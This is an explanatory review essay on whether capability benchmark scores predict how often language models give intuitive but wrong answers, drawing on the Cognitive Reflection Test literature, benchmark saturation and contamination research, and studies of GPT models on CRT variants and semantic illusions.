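# Do benchmark scores predict how reliably language models reason when the intuitive answer is wrong?

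## The question and the terms it needs

The bat-and-ball problem is a short arithmetic question whose intuitive answer is wrong. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The number that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

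In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), Shane Frederick combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which psychologists use to measure whether people check their first thought. In the second problem, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the reader has to say how long 100 machines take to make 100. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the reader has to say when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, because the patch doubled on the last day, but it is tempting to halve 48 and say day 24. Of the 3,428 people who took the test in Frederick's studies, most of them students, 17% solved all three problems and 33% solved none.

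Researchers now put questions of this kind to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They also give these models standard tests of ability, and the best models score near the maximum on many of them. It is an open question whether a high score on those tests means that a model will seldom give an answer that seems obvious but is wrong.

A lure is the wrong answer that a question is designed to suggest, such as 10 cents, 100 minutes or 24 days. An intuitive trap is a question that has a strong lure but takes little knowledge or calculation to answer correctly. An intuitive error is giving the lure as the answer. The lure share is the fraction of wrong answers that are the lure. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports that on the bCRT, a version of the test, 41.1% of human answers were lures and 22.8% were other errors, so the lure share was about 64%.

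Frederick gives several grounds for thinking that the lure comes first. It dominates among the wrong answers. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often written 10 cents and crossed it out for 5, never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem easier: they guessed that 92% of people would get it right, against a guess of 62% from those who answered 5 cents. And people do much better on a sister problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. The bagel costs 12 cents. That takes more arithmetic than the ball does, but no wrong number offers itself on the way. The banana and the bagel serve as a rough matched control, a version of a question without the lure, which lets a researcher separate the effect of the trap from the difficulty of the sum. (Psychologists still dispute how much of a CRT score is checking and how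 much is mathematical ability.)

### Fast and slow thinking

Frederick explains the test by distinguishing two kinds of mental process. Intuition, or System 1, is immediate and effortless, as when a student recognises the maths teacher who walks into the room. Reflection, or System 2, takes effort, motivation and learned rules, as when someone works out the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. The square root problem has no lure because no answer springs to mind. In the bat-and-ball problem, people intuitively think of 10 cents and have to reflect to reject it. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the names System 1 and System 2, and AI researchers borrowed them. In the usage that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a model thinks fast if it answers straight away and slowly if it writes out its steps first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on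 Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) calls this analogy "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it compares observable inputs and outputs, not the underlying computation.

Writing out steps helps a language model because the model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. If a model has to give the price of the ball immediately, "10 cents" may be a likely continuation. If it first writes the equation, the equation becomes part of the text, and "5 cents" becomes the more likely answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly describes reasoning as a narrowing of probabilities that makes the correct answer more probable.

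Users first got models to write out intermediate steps by asking for them, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of these steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that such models deliberate at length without being told to. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey, gives OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. Current models also have a reasoning effort setting, from none to high, that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

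In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, models took reflection tests while playing human characters, each from a written profile. Switching reasoning off removed most of the lures that Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had given, whereas the analogy, taken literally, predicts more lures. The models had probably used their reasoning to work out what mistake the character would make. If so, the result has little bearing on a model that answers for itself, but it does show that an error that looks like haste can come from long deliberation. *CogBattery* (2026), which ran 54 models through text versions of 13 kinds of psychological task, warns more generally that a model can show an effect in the same direction as people do and still make different errors. So "intuitive error", when applied to a model, describes only the answer it gave, not how it reached that answer.

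### Benchmarks and their ceilings

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually hard ones, with a rule for marking the answers. The score is the share of tasks the model solves, so a model that solves 180 of 200 scores 90%. A different 200 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error of a score s on n independent tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is about 2 percentage points here, so it is hard to tell a 90% model from a 92% model.

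A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are close together near the top of the scale. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The calculation uses √n in place of the test-set size n, so that a few very large test sets don't dominate the results. Five equal scores give an index of 1, and a gap of one standard error gives 0.37. Of the 60 text benchmarks examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

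The ARC-AGI tests, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, show how quickly this can happen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that at least two untrained members of the public solved every task in the second. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November 2026, show ten entries since June tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the best scores on ARC-AGI-2, at 95.8%, and ARC-AGI-3, at 100%. In July the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.16%. However, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that each run on the third test uses one of two harnesses (the software around the model). One carries forward notes that the model selects, the other preserves the model's earlier reasoning, and scores from different harnesses are not strictly comparable.

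Scores reach the ceiling partly because models have become better at the tasks. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, may also contribute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists contamination and wrong answer keys among the things that distort scores, and argues against equating a result on a mathematics benchmark with mathematical ability. Contamination in the strict sense is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with hidden questions were about as saturated as public ones, although they had only a handful of hidden ones to compare. They suspect that developers tune their models to a familiar format over the years even when the questions stay secret.

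Developers also choose which scores to publish. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had scored above 80%, and companies tended to drop a test once their models did well on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and adds that a developer may leave out a test because of cost or positioning. Deveci and Ataman also found that the three companies adopted no new benchmark of commonsense reasoning after 2023. Many intuitive traps are commonsense questions, so the scores published with a new model mostly come from other kinds of task.

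Individual tests become less useful over time, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. People often use it when they want a single figure for a model's overall capability.

### What "predict" can mean

"Predict" has four senses here, and a claim that benchmark scores predict intuitive errors may be true in one sense and false in another.

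- The level: models with high scores rarely give the lure. To check this, a researcher gives traps to high-scoring models and counts the errors, preferably with matched controls alongside. *BrainBench* (2026) did so with eight models and 20 kinds of trap. The models averaged 80.0% correct where they had to keep track of something's changed state, but only 40.0% where a short distance distracts from the fact that an object has to be present.
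- The ranking: of two models, the one with the higher score gives the lure less often. Here the evidence is a rank correlation over many models, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI finds a median of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It also warns that models released years apart will fall in the same order on almost any test, so a high correlation may be of little help with two models from the same month.
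- The single question: which traps will catch this model. Only results question by question can show this. Two models that each solve three quarters of a set of traps may fail on different quarters, and no average records which.
- The single run: whether a model that answered correctly once will do so again. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and the evidence has to come from repeated attempts. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish plain failure from performance that looks adequate and is in fact unstable.

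The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of single attempts at a set of traps. It may fail on the same tenth of the questions every time, or fail on each question one time in ten. The average is the same, but only in the first case could a user avoid the errors by knowing which questions cause them.

Benchmark scores can also rank models correctly without showing how often they fail. Suppose three models give the lure on 60%, 50% and 40% of traps, and the models with higher benchmark scores give it less often. The scores rank the models perfectly, but the best model still fails on 40% of traps. A saturated benchmark may not rank the models at all. If ten models are tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, their scores there don't show which one gives the lure most often, even if all ten rarely give it.

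A dissociation occurs when models with similar capability scores differ widely on traps, or when one model does well on one measure and badly on another. The ARC Prize results contain an example that doesn't involve traps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small 2.55%. The first two benchmarks gave no hint of this gap, though a difference in harness might account for some of it.

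### Two positions

One view is that models get better at handling intuitive traps as their general capability improves, just as they do at other tasks. The best support for this view is how closely scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum accounts for about half of the variation, and the benchmarks have positive and fairly even weights in it. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, has a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 of GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. In those data, models that were good at science tended to be good at trick questions too. The history of ARC-AGI also supports this view. Its puzzles were easy for people and hard for models, but models have since improved on them, as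 they have on other benchmarks.

The same article gives two possible explanations for this pattern. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, which all improve because developers pay for work on each of them. Benchmark scores would look much alike in both worlds, but resistance to traps would differ. A better model would resist traps in a deep world even if nobody had worked on them, whereas in a contingent world it would need that work.

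On the opposing view, a score reflects both recall of familiar patterns and reasoning from the question as asked, so it can rise through better recall while models still fall for misleading questions. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) supports this view with an experiment on graduate economics problems. Adding a red herring that left each problem and its correct answer unchanged lowered accuracy by about twelve percentage points, whether or not the models reasoned by default. Deveci and Ataman raise a similar doubt because performance drops when a new and harder test replaces an old one in the same field. Neither finding is decisive, since a red herring makes a problem harder for people too, and a new test may be harder for reasons unrelated to recall. The loss of accuracy would count against the first view, as a claim about ranking, only if it were as large in the most capable models as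 in weaker ones.

In a recent post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi credits GPT-6.2 Astra with very high intelligence but complains that it solves extremely hard problems while struggling to see what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, and misreading a request is different from falling for a lure.

Both sides can accept that models will eventually answer any well-known trap correctly. The bat-and-ball problem has been in print for two decades, usually with its solution, so a model can produce "5 cents" from memory. The two sides disagree about how models will do on traps that were not in their training data. In its article, Epoch AI proposes testing the general issue by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general capability dimension. Newly written traps would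 be a reasonable candidate, at least until they are published and can be included in training data.

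## What reflection tests measure in people

Frederick ran 35 studies with the CRT over 26 months, beginning in January 2003. The mean score was 1.24 out of 3, but it varied widely by location, with means of 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 1.18 at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor and 0.57 at the University of Toledo. Even at MIT, only 48% of respondents solved all three problems. For most of his analyses, Frederick compared people who scored 3 with people who scored 0.

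High and low scorers made different choices about money. Offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, 60% of high scorers chose to wait, against 35% of low scorers. The gap was much smaller for long delays. For example, 46% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers preferred $100 in ten years to $9 now. Frederick tentatively suggests that a thoughtful person can find good reasons to distrust a payment ten years away, but hardly any for giving up $400 to avoid a month's wait. High scorers also took more risks to win money. Given a choice between a sure $500 and a 15% chance of $1,000,000, 60% of them gambled, against 31% of low scorers. But they were less willing to gamble to avoid a loss. Only 31% of high scorers, against 54% of low scorers, preferred a 75% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $100, although the gamble loses $150 on average.

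Comparing only the lowest and highest scorers makes the link look stronger than it is. Across all scores, the CRT had a correlation of only 0.12 with an index of patience and 0.22 with willingness to take a gamble that pays more on average than the sure sum, but 0.44 with scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Frederick argued for the CRT on the grounds that it was the best or second-best predictor for each of four kinds of choice, and the only test related to all four. But because the CRT overlaps so much with academic ability, it might predict choices because of that ability, with its tempting wrong answers adding nothing.

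### The dispute over lures

Every problem in the original CRT is a mathematics problem. The bat-and-ball problem is an equation with two unknowns, the widgets problem is about rates, and the lily pads problem is about exponential growth. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, proposed that the test works because its problems are good mathematics questions. They searched a bank of questions for a graduate admissions test and picked six on which people gave one wrong answer faster than the right one, which suggests that the wrong answer was a lure. They combined these with six CRT problems and twelve mathematics questions without a lure. A group of 252 online workers answered all 24, along with reasoning problems and choices about time and risk.

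If resisting a lure is a separate ability, some people should do well on ordinary mathematics and badly on the CRT, or the reverse. Attali and Bar-Hillel looked for this with confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates the abilities behind a set of answers and how closely they are correlated. The ability behind the CRT problems correlated 0.90 with the ability behind the other questions, and 0.92 in a second study with 1,286 people preparing for the admissions test. Attali and Bar-Hillel considered these correlations too high to treat the two as separate abilities. Lures didn't improve prediction either, since in the first study five CRT problems and the five best mathematics questions without a lure had the same correlation, 0.52, with the score on the reasoning problems and choices.

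Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, reached the same conclusion with 506 students in Zagreb and different questions. They also used syllogisms with believable conclusions that don't follow, such as "All flowers have petals; roses have petals; so roses are flowers." These syllogisms have a lure and need no mathematics, yet much of their correlation with other reasoning tasks disappeared once the researchers controlled for scores on a numeracy test without lures. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, split CRT performance into two parts, rejecting the lure and then calculating correctly. In their first study, calculation helped predict people's decisions, but rejecting the lure did not.

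The two sides then designed and ran a study together to test their disagreement. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an adversarial collaboration. Attali and Bar-Hillel took part, as did Frederick and Kahneman. The researchers recruited 4,407 people online, who solved an eight-item CRT and then eight mathematics questions from the Graduate Record Exam (GRE). The GRE questions were about as hard as the CRT problems but had no dominant lure. In one of the CRT problems, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Only 26% gave the correct price of the hammer, $15, while 67% answered $30.

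The researchers compared how well the two tests predicted four other things. One was numeracy, measured with plain arithmetic. The second was a set of beliefs: accepting evolution, and rejecting religion, the paranormal and meaningless sentences that sound profound. The third was preferences about time and risk. The last was a score on eight questions that had lures but needed little or no mathematics. (*Tell Us What You Really Think*, a study of a verbal reflection test, gives an example of such a question: if you pass the runner in second place, what place are you in? The answer is second, but many people think of first.)

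After participants had answered everything except the numeracy questions, they also saw which CRT and mathematics items they had got wrong and could correct them. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. Participants no longer had to notice their errors unprompted, but they still had to do the mathematics. The corrected score should therefore predict behaviour better than the first score if the CRT predicts behaviour through mathematical ability, and worse if it does so through the habit of checking.

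The table shows two regressions for each outcome. A coefficient of 0.46 means that the outcome rises by 0.46 standard deviations when that test score rises by one standard deviation and the other score in the regression stays fixed.

| Outcome | Mathematics test | CRT | CRT, first attempt | CRT, after second chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
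| Time and risk preferences | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Lures without mathematics | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The first two columns of numbers come from one regression and the last two from the other. The CRT predicted everything except numeracy better than the mathematics test did. The second chance made the CRT behave more like a mathematics test, as the reflection account predicts, except that it made no overall difference for beliefs. The collaborators concluded that the CRT measures both cognitive reflection and mathematics, and that questions without mathematics can also measure reflection.

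This reversal is smaller than it sounds, because Meyer and colleagues estimate the correlation between the abilities behind the two tests at 0.88, close to the figure Attali and Bar-Hillel had found. The new study had many more participants. It also included outcomes that look less like mathematics problems, which Attali and Bar-Hillel had suggested in 2020 might give a different result. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims rely on a statistical correction for the unreliability of short tests. In people, then, general ability and resistance to lures are closely correlated, but a mathematics score doesn't capture everything that matters on questions with lures.

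### Controls for a model

Testing a language model requires the same comparison. If a model misses 30% of a set of trap questions, the lures may be to blame, or the model may be poor at rates and percentages. If it misses only 5% of equally hard questions without lures, the lures raised its error rate by 25 percentage points. If it misses 30% of those too, the lures didn't raise its error rate, even if the individual mistakes look foolish.

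"Equally hard" has to mean equally hard for the model. The GRE questions were about as difficult as the CRT for people, who find the CRT hard largely because of its lures. A current model might solve all the GRE questions, which would make them a poor match. One solution is to write a matched control for each trap, as the banana-and-bagel problem is for the bat-and-ball problem. Another is to choose questions without lures that models miss as often as those with lures, then test, as the 2024 study did, whether the score on questions with lures predicts anything that the other score doesn't. The second approach needs results from many models.

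A researcher can also give a model the same second chance that people get, by telling it that its answer is wrong, without saying why, and seeing whether it finds the right one. If it does, it could already do the calculation. The researcher would have to challenge some correct answers too, to check whether the model changes any answer that someone disputes.

### Seeing the questions before

The CRT is so well known that many participants have already seen it. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) followed 14,053 people who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These workers took the test up to 25 times between November 2013 and April 2015, and their scores rose by an average of only 0.024 items per exposure. On each attempt, they missed 90% of the problems they had missed the time before. People who said they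 had seen the test scored much higher than others, mostly because good solvers are more likely to remember it.

Most of these workers never learned whether their answers were right. A smaller group had taken an earlier version in which the researchers told them the answers were not 10, 100 or 24. They averaged 1.67 correct answers before this feedback and 2.07 when they returned months later.

Exposure may do more harm to other versions of the test. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 473 adults both the CRT2, a four-item version with less mathematics, and their new bCRT. Between 40% and 74% of participants had seen each CRT2 item before, compared with 5% to 32% for the bCRT. The CRT2's reliability (how consistently its items measure the same thing) had fallen to 0.24, from 0.51 when it was new. People with higher bCRT scores made more use of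 good evidence when they explained decisions in written scenarios, such as whether to take a prescribed medicine. CRT2 scores showed no statistically significant link of this kind after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the bCRT was also harder, and the correlation between the tests was 0.26 after adjusting for familiarity, so exposure may not fully explain the CRT2's weaker results.

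A model trained on a CRT problem differs from these workers because training adjusts its parameters to predict the training text more accurately, including any published solutions. The workers who got feedback are the nearest human comparison, but they learned only which of their answers were wrong. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick argue that people who doubt an answer, look up the solution and remember it have shown the qualities the test is meant to detect. That argument doesn't apply to a model, because its developer supplied the solutions it was trained on.

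Language models can learn errors as well as correct answers from their training text. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that this text includes descriptions of how people respond to the tests, so a model that answers "10 cents" may be reproducing those descriptions. The paper proposes asking other language models to forecast a result based on the literature. If they can, training text alone might explain the result, though a successful forecast wouldn't prove that it does.

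### Whether the test carries over to models

For a CRT score to mean the same for a model as for a person, the model would have to make the same errors for the same reasons, and its scores would have to go with the same other behaviour. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the formal requirement, which is called measurement invariance. Let Xᵢ be the score on question i and ξ the trait that the test is meant to measure. Then

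Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. The test is invariant if people and models with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores. Memorisation breaks this condition. A model that has memorised the bat-and-ball problem answers correctly whatever its ξ, so λ is close to zero, and the answer reveals nothing about the trait.

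The reasons for an error are hard to establish even in people. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 students on the CRT and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. On two of the three problems, students who gave the lure were not reliably faster than those who answered correctly. Some may have tried hard but lacked the mathematics, and others may have spent the time justifying their first thought. But Attali and Bar-Hillel found that lures came faster than other wrong answers on every problem they timed, so haste probably explains some of these errors. Stupple and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people's lure share did not reliably correlate with how much they said they trusted intuition. To find out why a model succeeds or fails, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) recommends combining behavioural experiments with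 interpretability methods, which examine the model's internal workings.

Results from other psychological tests are discouraging about whether the CRT's correlations with other behaviour hold in models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models tended to agree both with statements about their personality and with the opposite statements. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that when 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires, a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, although the questionnaires measure many different traits. But most of these questionnaires have no correct answers, and a model can't do well on the CRT by agreeing with everything. These failures are therefore a reason to check whether the CRT works on models,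 not proof that it fails too.

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Psychology* that psychological experiments on models can reveal patterns of behaviour that performance benchmarks miss, and that this will matter more as models become more powerful and opaque. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, acknowledges that it is unresolved whether human tests are valid for models.

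Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) give an empirical reason for caution in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. When they made small changes in wording that greatly altered a question's meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's, even with CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on data from psychological experiments.

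These objections mostly apply to claims about traits, not to a count of how often a model gives the lure. The count still requires unfamiliar questions and matched controls, and generalising from it also requires evidence that models which give the lure on the test do so elsewhere. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, recommends behavioural tests that resemble the tasks models will do.

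## Reflection tests given to language models

An early study gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the three original CRT problems word for word. Three questions are too few for a statistical comparison, and GPT-3's training data probably contained the problems and their solutions. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) used 200 new questions to avoid both difficulties. The figures here come from the paper's 2023 revision, which added ChatGPT.

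The set contains 50 variants of each CRT problem. In one bat-and-ball variant, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the intuitive answer is 40 cents. In a widgets variant, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. Four people would also take 7 hours to tailor 4 jackets, but the intuitive answer is 4 hours. In a lily-pads variant, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, but the intuitive answer is 30. The researchers generated the first two types automatically, and freelancers who did not know the hypothesis wrote the third.

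The freelancers also wrote 50 semantic illusions, questions containing a false detail that is easy to overlook. The best-known example is how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. One of the new questions is where on their bodies whales have their gills. These questions require general knowledge but no mathematics, so weak algebra can't explain a model's errors on them.

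Ten OpenAI models answered all 200 questions: GPT-1, GPT-2 XL, six versions of GPT-3, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The researchers set the models to always choose the most probable token and recorded one answer per question, so the study doesn't show how much a model's answers vary between attempts. The researchers also recruited 500 people online, gave each of them one question of each kind, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or another outside resource.

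The researchers marked the models' answers by hand as correct, intuitive (the lure) or atypical (any other wrong answer). When asked about the bats, for instance, GPT-1 answered "a lot", and GPT-2 XL answered that the colony would take 60 days to double in size.

### The lure share and its rise and fall

With this coding, one can calculate the lure share, the fraction of wrong answers that are the lure. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 trap questions wrong. The first gives the lure 9 times, for a lure share of 0.9, and the second gives it 3 times, for a lure share of 0.3. Both models are 90% accurate, but only the first shows a systematic intuitive error. Most of the second model's mistakes have some other cause, perhaps faulty arithmetic, and it might well make as many mistakes on matched controls.

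The table gives the results for the 150 CRT variants, with lure shares calculated from the published percentages.

| | Correct | Lure | Other error | Lure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% | under 6% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
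| ChatGPT-4 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The small models seldom gave the lure because most of their answers made little sense. Even their correct answers look accidental, since all but one came on variants of the widgets problem, where a model can be right by repeating the most frequent number in the question. Larger models gave fewer nonsensical answers and more lures, and davinci-003, the last GPT-3 model before ChatGPT, gave the lure more often than people did. Lures suddenly became rare with ChatGPT.

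So intuitive errors can become more common as models improve, then less common as they improve further. A model has to be good enough to treat the potato and the camera as a subtraction problem before 40 cents becomes a likely answer, and it has to be better still to set up the equation. Someone extrapolating from the GPT-3 models would have wrongly expected the next model to give the lure at least as often. Accuracy alone is also misleading, since babbage scored three times as high as davinci-003.

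The study is not direct evidence about benchmark scores, because it ordered models by size and generation and did not compare their results with scores on other tests. It also covers only one company's models. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an alternative version of the work, included models from other companies and found a similar rise. On a different set of CRT variants and semantic illusions, BLOOM gave the lure 56% of the time and LLaMA 63%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the davinci models.

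Hagendorff and Fabi also removed the wording that sets each CRT trap. davinci-003 had answered 5.3% of the unaltered questions correctly. It got all the bat-and-ball variants right without the phrase "more than", 98% of the lily-pads variants without "doubles" or "triples", and 86% of the widgets variants when the numbers no longer formed a tempting series. These controls have no lure, but they are not well matched to the originals in difficulty. Without "more than", the bat-and-ball problem becomes a simple subtraction, whereas Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem still requires an equation. The experiment shows that davinci-003 could read the questions and do simple sums, but not that it could have solved the equation without the lure.

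### Answers without written steps

The GPT-3 models replied in a few words or a sentence, while 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and 85% of ChatGPT-4's included some written reasoning. To test whether the reasoning explained the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues asked both ChatGPT models for the shortest possible answer, with no explanation, and the models stopped writing out their reasoning.

ChatGPT-4's accuracy on the 150 questions fell only from 95% to 88% when it didn't write out its steps, but this small drop hid the return of a systematic error. With written steps, it made seven errors, none of them the lure. Without them, it made 18 errors, and 15 (83%) were lures.

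Short answers made little difference to ChatGPT-3.5's overall accuracy, but its score fell from 100% to 80% on the bat-and-ball variants and rose from 56% to 88% on the lily-pads variants. On the lily-pads variants, it had often made mistakes while working through the exponential growth, and answering briefly avoided them. In the main test, it gave the lure 22 times, always on widgets variants, and 19 of those answers came even after written reasoning.

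Hagendorff and colleagues argue that these models' lures can only come from a process like System 1, because the models have no internal equivalent of System 2. That is plausible for a model that answers at once, but 19 of ChatGPT-3.5's lures came at the end of a chain of steps, and the researchers liken such chains to System 2.

The researchers also tried the opposite change, adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the questions for davinci-003. Lure answers fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because other errors replaced many of the lures. Later, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no reliable reduction in six decision biases when models reasoned for longer.

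ChatGPT-4 did well even without written steps, so something else must have improved. Size is unlikely to explain the change as a whole, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by further training davinci-003, and the two are probably about as large. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest two other explanations. OpenAI had improved its training on human feedback, in which people write example answers and rank the model's own. The training data may also have contained enough CRT-like problems for the model to learn the pattern. The researchers could not test either explanation, because OpenAI published little about the training.

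### Semantic illusions

A model can't detect the error in a question that places the Sagrada Família in Madrid unless it has learned where the church is. The researchers therefore tested for the relevant fact whenever a model gave the intuitive but wrong answer. For example, if it answered that Antoni Gaudí designed the famous church in Madrid, they reset it and asked where the church was. If it answered incorrectly, they reclassified the original answer from "intuitive" to "atypical".

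After this check, davinci-003 still gave the lure to 72% of the semantic illusions and a correct answer to 18%. People gave the lure 64% of the time and were correct 26% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 was correct on 74% and ChatGPT-4 on 88%, so lures again rose and then fell. The remaining errors differed from those on the CRT variants, since five of ChatGPT-4's six errors on the 50 illusions were lures. Six errors are too few to estimate the share of lures precisely, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model that avoids the lure on one kind of trap will avoid it on another.

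*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) extends the term "semantic illusion" from questions to answers. It calls a model's wrong answer a semantic illusion if the same model, without further training, can correctly answer the same question or an equivalent one. Like the check on the Sagrada Família, this definition excludes errors that come from missing knowledge.

The lure may not always be a bad answer to these questions. One example is the question of which two Japanese cities the nuclear bombs "Fat Boy and Little Man" were dropped on. The bombs' names were Fat Man and Little Boy, but someone who asks this probably wants to know the cities. Hagendorff and colleagues raise the issue themselves. People often let small mistakes pass to keep a conversation going, and a model that does the same may be more pleasant to talk to, but it also leaves false statements uncorrected. The CRT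 problems don't have this ambiguity, because the answer "10 cents" doesn't help anyone who asks the price of the ball.

### Contamination and changed questions

A correct answer to one of the original CRT problems no longer shows that a model can resist the intuitive wrong answer, because the model may have memorised the published solution. If the model gives the intuitive wrong answer, that is still informative, because it had the chance to learn the solution.

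*LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) measures how familiar a model is with the wording of a test item. A model assigns a probability to each next token as it reads. If the text was in its training data, the model can easily predict the later tokens after reading the first few. LogProber turns these probabilities into a score, and a score below 1 suggests that the model has seen the text. For Llama 1 7B, an early model from Meta, the score averaged −0.40 on the original Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) items and 2.64 on reworded items published after its training.

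The researchers then trained the model on the new items in different ways. Training on questions and answers together raised its accuracy and lowered the score, as expected. Training only on the questions lowered the score but did not improve accuracy. Training it only to produce the answers raised accuracy, but LogProber detected no contamination. Models are often trained this way to follow instructions, so a model may have learned the answer to a question without LogProber detecting it. This makes it hard to certify that a published test is uncontaminated.

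Newer models may also have memorized more of the published tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 recalled key information from the items of a psychological questionnaire with a success rate of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o.

The alternative is to change the questions, and different changes rule out different kinds of memory. Rewording the bat-and-ball problem, for example as a glove and a ball, makes the text harder for a model to recognise, but "5 cents" is still correct. Changing the numbers makes that remembered answer wrong. If the glove and the ball cost $1.30 together and the glove costs $1.00 more, the ball costs 15 cents. A model can still get this right if it has learned to subtract the difference from the total and halve the result.

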